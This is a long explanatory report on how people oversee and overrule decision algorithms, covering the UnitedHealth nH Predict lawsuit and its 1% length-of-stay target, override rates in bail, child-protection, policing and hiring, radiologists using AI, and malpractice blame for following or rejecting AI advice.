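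According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 1,500 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients already in a facility. They use nH Predict to help schedule reviews. At each review, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. Only these physicians can deny coverage. A coordinator who approves days beyond the predicted date is therefore overriding the algorithm, although the company doesn't call its prediction a recommendation.

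### A margin of 1%

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that naviHealth's target for 2022 was to keep stays within 3% of the predicted days, and that the company narrowed the margin to less than 1% for 2023. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

One patient could thus stay an extra week if others left early, but the margin was small. One coordinator in STAT's reporting had 27 patients, and the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay for one of them. If it predicted the same for all 27, their stays would total 459 days. The 2022 target would then allow about 14 extra days across the whole group, and the 2023 target fewer than five.

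Chance alone could push a coordinator over that limit. Suppose the predictions are right on average but individual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days. With an average stay of 17 days, a coordinator with 27 patients at a time would see about 580 a year. Around three in ten coordinators would miss the 1% target even if every patient left on the right day.

A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to individual patients' care. The target would be more reasonable for the whole company, because chance differences would mostly cancel out. But STAT found it in a document setting out one case manager's goals (STAT's usual term for a coordinator) and in a presentation that tracked staff against it month by month.

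In STAT's example, a group that stayed only 90 days would also meet the target. If naviHealth applied the target that way, it rewarded coordinators more for keeping stays short than for agreeing with the algorithm.

### What is documented, alleged and denied

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients joined later. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the central allegations.

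| | STAT's evidence | The complaint | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1% target | Internal documents | The target limits employees' discretion | One of several measures, its spokesperson said in 2023; its 2026 answer denies the paragraph containing this allegation |
| Punishment for deviating | Accounts from former employees | The company disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate | Denied |
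| Coverage decided by algorithm | Accounts from employees, internal messages and some patients' records | The algorithm replaces individual review | Denied; medical directors apply Medicare's criteria |

The complaint cites STAT for both the target and the punishments, so it adds little independent evidence about either. It also goes further than STAT, which reported that coordinators who missed the target risked discipline and possibly dismissal. The complaint alleges that the company punishes coordinators who deviate, whether or not the patient needs more care.

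Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth dismissed in 2023, gave the most detailed account. She told STAT that the company had faulted her for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay goal, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Her account supports the claim that missing the length-of-stay goal counted against her, but it can't show that she would have kept her job if she had met it.

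Other former employees described pressure short of dismissal. They said managers challenged attempts to extend care past the predicted date and suggested retraining for staff who kept trying. Several of these former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding what patients needed and objected only to how managers applied it.

UnitedHealth's main defence is that coordinators can't deny care, so their performance measures can't show that medical directors relied on nH Predict. But a target for coordinators could increase denials without any director seeing a prediction. Suppose 40 of a coordinator's patients still need care on their predicted discharge dates. A coordinator with no target approves more days for all 40. One who fears missing the target refers 20 of them to medical directors, who wrongly deny five. Because of the target, those five patients lose care they needed, although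 a doctor made every denial.

Some evidence also suggests that directors saw the predictions. In 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days in a nursing home. Records that STAT obtained show that a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate in concluding that she no longer qualified for coverage. Her insurer, a different company, stopped paying on the 17th day. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Citing the estimate doesn't prove that the director relied on it, and one case can't show how common the practice was.

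### Why 90% is not the algorithm's error rate

The plaintiffs allege in their complaint that UnitedHealth knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". They base that figure on appeals, alleging that more than 90% of denials are reversed, either by the insurer or by an administrative law judge, a federal official who hears appeals at a later stage. Lagasse, in *UnitedHealth AI algorithm allegedly led to Medicare Advantage denials, lawsuit claims*, reported that the original complaint tied the figure to the judges' hearings.

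A reversal rate covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, gives figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals to approve care in advance, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Out of every 100 refusals, about 12 were appealed and 10 overturned. Nobody knows how many of the other 88 were wrong, so even if every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals could range from about 10% to 98%.

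The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, but that figure comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly serve younger people. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage was about 60 times higher.

A reversal doesn't always show that the denial was wrong. The complaint itself alleges that once a case reaches a judge, UnitedHealth usually defaults or agrees to pay so that the case goes no further. If that is true, a high reversal rate at that stage partly reflects the company's decision not to argue. Several named plaintiffs lost earlier appeals, but that doesn't prove their denials were right either.

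The larger problem is that nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need, while an appeal reviews the insurer's decision to stop paying. An estimate of 17 days for a patient who needs 18 is very good, but a denial on day 17 is still wrong. If an insurer cut off every patient on the predicted day, an algorithm that was always one day short could produce a 100% reversal rate. The 90% figure also leaves out everyone who recovered on schedule and never received a denial.

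Measuring the algorithm's accuracy would be difficult. NaviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study comparing predicted discharge dates with patients' outcomes. Once the target was in force, comparing predictions with actual stays wouldn't show whether the algorithm was accurate, because coordinators had a reason to make the two match. Even without a target, the physician Ziad Obermeyer told STAT, the length of a stay depends on money, insurance and family support as well as health. An algorithm trained on past stays may base its predictions on when similar patients left, including those who left because they could no longer pay.

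Still, if most people who challenge a denial win, the insurer has good reason to check the denials that nobody challenged.

### The case since March 2026

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two contract claims go ahead. Those two claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions.

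The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence about incentives. UnitedHealth had offered its criteria for evaluating medical directors, but not those for coordinators. The court ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for both groups, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents discussing nH Predict and its internal AI board's reviews of the algorithm, but not the algorithm's source code or underlying medical guidelines.

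To explain why older records mattered, the court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth also brought a new review process. It is even weaker evidence about the 1% target, which came later. Some of the extra denials may also have ended unnecessary stays. STAT notes that nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary.

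*Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs* (Hilton, 2026) reported the first extension of the deadline for producing these records. In May, the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*).

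Those dates may have moved. On 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The defence rests on the filed-rate doctrine, which can block lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. It matters because, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), one of the plaintiffs' measures of damages is the extra amount members paid for plans that did not provide the promised review.

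Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) allows arguments until April 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. Neither court has yet decided whether the algorithm replaced human judgment.

### Prices and stock: a better setting for a target

Adherence targets can also prevent mistakes. The Upwork workers, and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study who had the almost perfect AI, would have done better by following every recommendation, so an employer with staff like these has reason to discourage overrides.

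A retailer can find out more easily than a health insurer whether its staff are like that. Suppose a retail chain's software recommends 1,000 price cuts and managers override 200. Sixty of the overrides each add $50 in profit, and the other 140 each lose $40. The company then sets a target of 90% adherence, so managers give up 100 overrides. The effect on profit depends on which overrides they give up.

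| | No target | Managers give up mostly bad overrides | Managers give up as many good as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Good overrides left | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Bad overrides left | 140 | 50 | 90 |
| Effect of overrides on profit | −$2,600 | +$500 | −$3,100 |

Both groups of managers meet the target, but one group turns a loss into a small profit and the other makes the loss worse. The second result is plausible if good overrides take more work than bad ones. A manager has to find out that roadworks will keep customers away next week and then act on it, whereas changing a price on a hunch takes little effort.

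The chain could learn which result it was getting by introducing the target in a random half of its shops and comparing profits after a season. A warehouse could run the same test with recommended order quantities, counting the cost of unsold stock and shortages. Both companies bear most of the cost of a bad decision and see it in their accounts. An insurer that ends a patient's care too early, by contrast, saves money at first and may never learn that the patient fell at home.

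### When nurses need permission to disagree

A rule about who may approve an exception can have much the same effect as a target. Until November 2023, STAT reported, naviHealth's frontline reviewers, mostly nurses and therapists, could not approve rehabilitation for certain groups of patients, including most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and had to send these requests to a physician. A current and a former employee said that the physicians nearly always refused. NaviHealth rejected this description, saying that it did not know its denial rates and that complicated cases needed a doctor's expertise. The rules came from managers, not from nH Predict, but they made it harder to approve care than to refuse it.

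A hospital creates a similar imbalance if nurses can follow a computer alert on their own but need a doctor's permission, or a written justification, to dismiss it. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection, and ten of the patients have it. When nurses can dismiss alerts freely, they dismiss 60, one of them wrongly. When they need permission, they dismiss only 30, all correctly. Under the rule, nurses catch one more case of sepsis but carry out 29 needless sets of tests. If each set takes 20 minutes, that is nearly ten hours of nursing time, which may be justified to catch one case of sepsis but could also delay care for other patients.

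Requiring a doctor's permission to override an alert has an advantage over an adherence target if the doctor examines the patient, because the nurse's disagreement then leads to a second opinion. Requiring written reasons can also help the hospital correct the system, for example if nurses keep dismissing alerts because a patient's heart rate rose after exercise. But to avoid the paperwork, nurses who are short of time may follow an alert they believe is wrong, just as the online workers in Beck's experiment made fewer corrections when correcting took an extra step. The hospital would then record fewer overrides and might conclude that its alerts had improved.

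### What the employer would need to know

An adherence target pays off if the overrides it prevents would have done more harm than good. Let s be the share of prevented overrides that would have been right, B the average benefit of a right one and C the average cost of a wrong one. The target helps when

s < C/(B + C)

In the shops, a right override gains $50 (B) and a wrong one loses $40 (C), so the target helps if fewer than 44% of the overrides it prevents would have been right. In a nursing home, a right override might prevent a serious fall, while a wrong one pays for a few unnecessary days. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the target helps only if fewer than one in eleven of the prevented overrides would have been right. That share may be higher than the share among all overrides, because a target may discourage the best ones first.

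Adherence records aren't enough to estimate s, because they don't show which decisions were correct or what a worker would have done without the target. NaviHealth could have estimated it by exempting a random group of coordinators from the target for several months. Independent clinicians who had seen neither the predictions nor the coordinators' scores would then assess a sample of patients from both groups on their predicted discharge dates. They would need to count both patients who stayed too long and those who lost coverage too soon. They would also need to report results separately for conditions such as strokes and hip fractures, because the algorithm may be reliable for one and poor for another. Following the patients after discharge would help to estimate B and C.

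The records that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce may show whether coordinators were penalized for approving extra days. Someone would have to review the medical files to find out whether patients needed those days.

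## How often do reviewers overrule algorithms, and are they right to?

An employer that sets a goal like naviHealth's 1% assumes that its staff overrule the algorithm too often. Courts and public agencies have some of the best records for testing that assumption. Many have counted how often officials overrule an algorithm, and in a few places researchers have also estimated whether the officials were right.

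### Override rates in public decisions

Polish job centres had the lowest rate of overruling. From 2014 they used software to sort unemployed people, based on a questionnaire, into three categories that determined what help each person could get. Clerks could accept or refuse the software's result, and they changed it in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

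In Spain, when a woman reports a violent partner, a police officer fills in a form with her and a program called VioGén estimates the risk of another attack. The risk level determines her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks to a guard at her house. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the program's risk level in 95% of cases.

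When someone reports possible neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-protection screener sees an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 for the family, and the highest scores set the default to "investigate". Staff agreed with 61% of those defaults and overruled the rest between December 2016 and November 2018, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

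The most detailed figures come from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges in the study overruled the algorithm 18% of the time.

| Decision | Place and period | Overruled | What the reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of help for a jobseeker | Poland, early years of the system | Just under 1% | Questionnaire answers and the calculated category |
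| Protection for a victim of partner violence | Spain, 2014 study | 5%, all upwards | The woman's account, police databases, other evidence and the risk level |
| Investigating a family with a very high score | Allegheny County, US, 2016–2018 | 39% | The report of neglect and the score |
| Bail, when the algorithm recommended release | US city, 2016–2020 | 12% | Two risk scores and everything behind them, the charges, and details such as race and address |
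| Bail, when the algorithm recommended detention | US city, 2016–2020 | 54% | The same |

Some of this variation reflects how free staff were to overrule the algorithm. The bail judges could do so for any reason. Polish clerks mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that the rules also made it hard to change a person's category. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, likewise finds that clerks' ability to oversee it depended on policy, organisation, professional standards and technology. In Spain, audit findings reposted by the AI Incident Database indicate that officers raise the risk level less often when they feel overworked.

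A low override rate can also hide disagreement that reviewers acted on earlier, when they entered the data. A Spanish officer marks each item on the form as present or absent, so an officer who is worried about a woman can mark a doubtful item as present and raise her risk level without overriding anything. Prison staff in Catalonia interview inmates, enter their findings into a program called RisCanvi, and then agree with its result in the great majority of cases, as AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes. The result they agree with partly reflects their own judgment.

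Neither the Polish nor the Spanish figure shows whether the overrides helped anyone. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) reports that most studies of VioGén came from researchers who had helped develop it.

A technical fault in Allegheny County gave screeners the wrong score for some families, which allows a partial test of their judgment. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines whether experienced screeners handled the fault better. Screeners in general overrode the tool appropriately in most of the affected cases, and they tended to catch families whose risk it had understated. They slightly favoured the tool when they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a report. This is good evidence that people can notice a badly wrong score when they have other information. But the paper judged overrides against the score the tool should have shown, so the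 results don't show whether children were safer.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Overrides are hard to judge because the decision usually prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without the override. For example, no one can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, or how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

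In Spain the decision also changes the outcome. If police guard a woman because of a high risk level and nobody attacks her, the level looks too high even if the guard saved her life. In 2014 the newspaper El Mundo published a leaked document about 15 women killed that year after reporting their attackers, 14 of whom VioGén had put at low or non-specific risk. The count is alarming, but it doesn't show how many of the 14 a more sceptical officer would have picked out. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of the women in active cases had a low rating in late 2024. At that share, about 13 of the 15 deaths would fall in the low group even if the ratings carried no information about who would be killed. If protection works, it also prevents deaths in the high group, so more of the remaining deaths are among women who had little protection.

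Allegheny County's tool predicts whether officials will decide to remove a child from home, and that decision is only a rough sign of harm.

A randomised trial can show whether an algorithm's advice changes judges' decisions by comparing those made with and without it. It can't show how any particular detained defendant would have behaved if released. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, developed a statistical method for the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, judges who received the assessment's recommendations in a trial followed them 70% of the time.

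### Bail judges against their algorithm

The judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers call either outcome misconduct. The judges usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes.

A judge might overrule the algorithm because they want to release more people than it would, or because they think it has ranked people wrongly. Angelova and colleagues isolated the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison is with the 80 whom the algorithm scores as safest. The effect of the judge's discretion is

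Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. A positive Δ means that the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's.

Court records contain the first M but not the second, because some of the algorithm's 80 stayed in jail. Angelova and colleagues estimated the second using the court's rota, which assigned cases to judges almost at random, so that judges on comparable shifts saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 14% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 15%. Extending that trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% for the whole group, including those who stayed in jail. The researchers repeated this for many cut-off scores.

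Without an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released, the records are nearly useless for comparing judges with the algorithm. The share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The comparison holds the number of releases constant, so for each additional defendant who was released and committed misconduct, another was jailed who would not have committed any. Across about 31,400 releases, that is roughly 750 people in each group.

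The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants, so a court administrator could not identify them by their override rates, just as a manager could not rank reviewers A and B that way. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after police had arrested a different defendant on release for a serious violent offence, although that arrest was almost irrelevant to the next person's risk. In a survey, the stronger judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

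The finding held when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they extrapolated in other ways. It has two main limits. The good judges are only about six of the 62, and the estimates for individuals are too imprecise to identify them, so the court couldn't simply let them keep their discretion. A judge who spends minutes on a report also has little chance to learn information the algorithm lacks, while a claims examiner with a full file or a nurse at the bedside has more.

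Research on offenders under supervision also gives little support for overrides. *Risk Assessment Overrides: Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction* examines officers' power to replace a risk tool's classification with their own.

### Managers who hire against the test

The same question arises in hiring when a manager rejects a candidate rated higher by a test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, using an algorithm based on which answers had predicted success in earlier workers. Managers could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because half left within 99 days and the firms paid for training in the first weeks.

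The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over either. The exception rate is that count divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of hires. Suppose ten green and ten yellow people apply for five jobs, and the manager hires four greens and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as six exceptions, one for each unhired green. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate across the firms was 22%, which doesn't mean that 22% of hires went against the test.

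Among 445 managers, those whose exception rate (how often they overruled the hiring test) was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6–7% less time. The test lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation above average.

Managers did not choose at random how often to make exceptions, and some may have had worse applicants to choose from. Hoffman and colleagues therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who got a job there later. Greens passed over for a red applicant stayed about 14% longer than the red applicant did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too noisy to rely on. People willing to wait for a job might be unusually keen on it, although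 the researchers found that waiting was not itself associated with better performance.

The data also didn't include job offers. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the hire was counted as an exception even though the manager hadn't overruled the algorithm. The result held when the researchers kept only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where these false exceptions should be less common. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of hires, had no clear relationship with exceptions, so there was no clear sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for leaving early by working faster.

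These managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues warn that managers' private judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs.

### AI alone, or AI with a professional

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same person decides with and without an algorithm, which the bail and hiring records do not. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history.

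Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, because the specialists assessed every patient. But an AI or radiologist who was right when the specialists were wrong would score lower.

The researchers measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided opinion scored 0.88, so the radiologists' opinions contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. Some of this information came from the clinical history, which reduced the radiologists' error by 4%.

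When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also reduced accuracy when the radiologist, working without the AI, was highly confident that a condition was absent.

Under-reliance can't be the whole explanation. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if people merely give good advice too little weight, it still improves their decisions, though by less than it could. Advice can make decisions worse if people also treat it as new evidence, the habit Moehring described. If a radiologist thinks a faint shadow is probably harmless, and the AI puts the chance of disease at 50% because of the same shadow, the radiologist may count the shadow twice. The researchers found both mistakes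 and calculated that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

The AI in the experiment dates from 2019. A newer one would probably outperform more of the radiologists, which strengthens the argument for letting it decide some cases alone. But greater accuracy wouldn't stop radiologists from counting the same shadow twice, once from their own reading and once from the AI's.

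In most other comparisons, people with an algorithm do better than people without one but worse than the algorithm alone, as the Upwork workers did. *Man and machine* describes the same ordering in a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which participants predicted how defendants would behave. But *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites work by Portela and colleagues as showing that prison risk assessments are most accurate when trained professionals follow a structured method and can overrule the model. Both findings could be true, since someone who interviews an inmate every six months may know things that a participant reading a short profile can't.

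### Overruling in one direction

Reviewers may overrule an algorithm more readily when it recommends one kind of decision than when it recommends the other. In the bail figures, judges were slightly harsher than the algorithm overall, although they rejected 54% of its recommendations to detain and only 12% of those to release. The algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants, so out of every 1,000, judges detained roughly 100 whom it would have released and released roughly 85 whom it would have detained. The two rates differ so much mainly because far more defendants were recommended for release than for detention, so the gap does not show that judges were more lenient than the algorithm.

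An experiment can remove that ambiguity by changing only the recommendation. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes one by Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys, published in The Accounting Review. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee, and an algorithm proposed either a high or a low rating for customer relationships. About 60% of managers used the rating when it was high, but only about 42% did when it was low. Those who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee. If an algorithm gave equal numbers of high and low ratings, an employer would see that managers used about half of them, but might not notice that they used the high ones more often.

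The researchers then tried two ways of giving managers more control. Letting them adjust the final score did not change their use of the low rating. Letting them change how much weight the algorithm gave to each part of the customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63%, apparently because managers felt they understood the calculation.

That is a large change, but it isn't clear that managers had accepted bad news. When they could reweight the feedback, they could have put more weight on whatever the employee did well, and a manager who raises a low score before using it has not become less lenient. UNSW BusinessThink doesn't report how far the scores moved. The study also measured whether managers used the algorithm, and it couldn't check whether the managers or the algorithm were right because the employee was hypothetical and had no true performance to compare with.

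### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Reviewers can make outcomes less fair when they overrule an algorithm, even though preventing unfair treatment is one reason to keep a person in charge. In Kentucky, officials introduced a pretrial risk tool partly to reduce the use of bail. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research showing that judges there ignored the tool's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. An audit of the algorithm alone would not have detected this, because the disparity came from the judges' choices about when to ignore it.

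In a natural experiment where only some bail cases came with a recommendation, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased judges' lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. In Kentucky, some defendants benefited more from such recommendations than others.

The mid-Atlantic study suggests that overrides can make decisions more or less fair. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also beat it on fairness. The weaker judges said in the survey that they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, which the algorithm doesn't use but which appears in the report judges read. *Ghosting the Machine* notes that human discretion has corrected algorithmic bias in other settings, so a general rule for or against overrides would be wrong in some settings. In Green and Chen's experiment, algorithmic advice led participants to wrongly rate fewer harmless defendants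 as dangerous, both Black and white, but its effect on high-risk defendants still differed by race.

### Does a human reviewer excuse a flawed system?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules requiring human review can do harm. He says people are mostly unable to do what the rules expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and discounting its biases. But because a person formally makes the decision, governments can adopt algorithms they could not otherwise defend, and blame that person when something goes wrong.

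In *Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010) and *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), state supreme courts allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing, reasoning that judges keep their discretion. The Wisconsin court accepted that the COMPAS risk score was imperfect. It relied on each judge to decide how much the score should count, which is a safeguard only if judges can tell when a score is wrong.

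Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that its form of human review works, and would give the public a chance to examine the evidence. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a related argument about recent American policy, warning that lawmakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment". The article draws mainly on Spatola's own experiments, in which people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers later missed even obvious errors.

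The best argument for letting reviewers overrule algorithms is that they can catch things no algorithm will. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives data errors and unusual facts as reasons to keep the power to override, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* cites cases in which record-keeping errors contributed to parole denials for prisoners who had made substantial progress. Someone who can check the prisoner's actual record may be the only person able to notice such errors. The screeners in Allegheny County noticed many of the wrong scores. On this view, badly designed review is a reason to give staff training, time and better incentives. European data-protection guidance already requires something similar. It says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*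 (2025), which also notes that nobody has fully defined what makes it meaningful.

The reply is a good argument against abolishing human review, but Green doesn't propose that. It is a weaker answer to the demand for evidence, since a reviewer who can correct a mistake can also introduce one. The bail study supports Green's first step in an unexpected way, because its judges did not simply defer to the algorithm. They overruled it in nearly a fifth of cases, and most of the judges made its decisions worse. If accuracy were the only concern, the remedy would be to give those judges less discretion, whereas the Polish clerks may have needed more.

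Green's standard would also be hard to meet. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of cases, near-random assignment and a single legal objective to estimate how many judges improved on the algorithm, and they still couldn't identify which judges did. Few agencies have such records, and an agency that assigns its hardest cases to its best staff will never produce them, because its assignments aren't close to random.

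## Who answers for a decision made with AI?

The bail judges who overruled their algorithm may have been thinking about blame as well as accuracy. A reviewer who wrongly overrules an AI has made the mistake alone, while one who follows a wrong output can point out that the AI made the same mistake. Others may reply that catching it was the reviewer's job.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
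|---|---|---|
| The reviewer follows it | Good decision, usually no complaint | Harm, and possible blame for trusting the AI |
| The reviewer overrules it | Harm, and possible blame for ignoring the AI | Good decision, though few people notice |

If overruling correct output attracts more blame than approving wrong output, a reviewer may approve output they believe is wrong. Suppose the insurance examiner expects blame worth $50 for approving a wrong draft and $80 for overruling a right one. An examiner who is 60% sure that a draft is wrong can expect to lose $30 by approving it (60% of $50) and $32 by overruling it (40% of $80). Approving it is slightly safer, whereas with equal penalties the examiner would overrule it.

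Experiments on legal blame cover only the two cases that end in harm, because a malpractice claim requires an injury.

### Accepting or rejecting advice on a cancer drug

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave American adults one of four versions of a malpractice case. In each version, an AI system in routine use at the hospital advises a doctor to give an ovarian cancer patient either the standard dose of a drug or five times as much. The doctor accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

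In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment and added German participants (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They also recruited German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the four ratings above them.

| Average rating (higher means less blame) | US public, 2020 (1,356 people) | US public, 2023 (1,202) | German public, 2023 (1,358) | German doctors, 2023–24 (248) |
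|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose advised, doctor rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor accepts | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose advised, doctor rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Average gain from following the AI | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average gain from giving the standard dose | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

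(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

These results don't support legal scholars' warning that malpractice law, because it favours standard care, would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, every group judged a doctor who accepted it more favourably than one who rejected it. A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave standard care was judged no more favourably than one who accepted it. The law as tested therefore favours following the AI when its advice is conventional, but does not clearly favour either choice when it isn't. The conclusion about unusual advice is less certain for German doctors. The 90% confidence interval for the advantage of accepting such advice runs from −0.12 to 0.67, so the advantage could be nearly as large as that of accepting standard advice.

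Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as the technology became more common. But among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71 in three years. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, which may explain part of the drop.

These ratings differ from verdicts because the participants heard no opposing experts and didn't deliberate with other jurors. In the 2023 experiment, even the doctors who rejected standard advice scored above the midpoint of 4, so the average participant leaned towards calling them reasonable.

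### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

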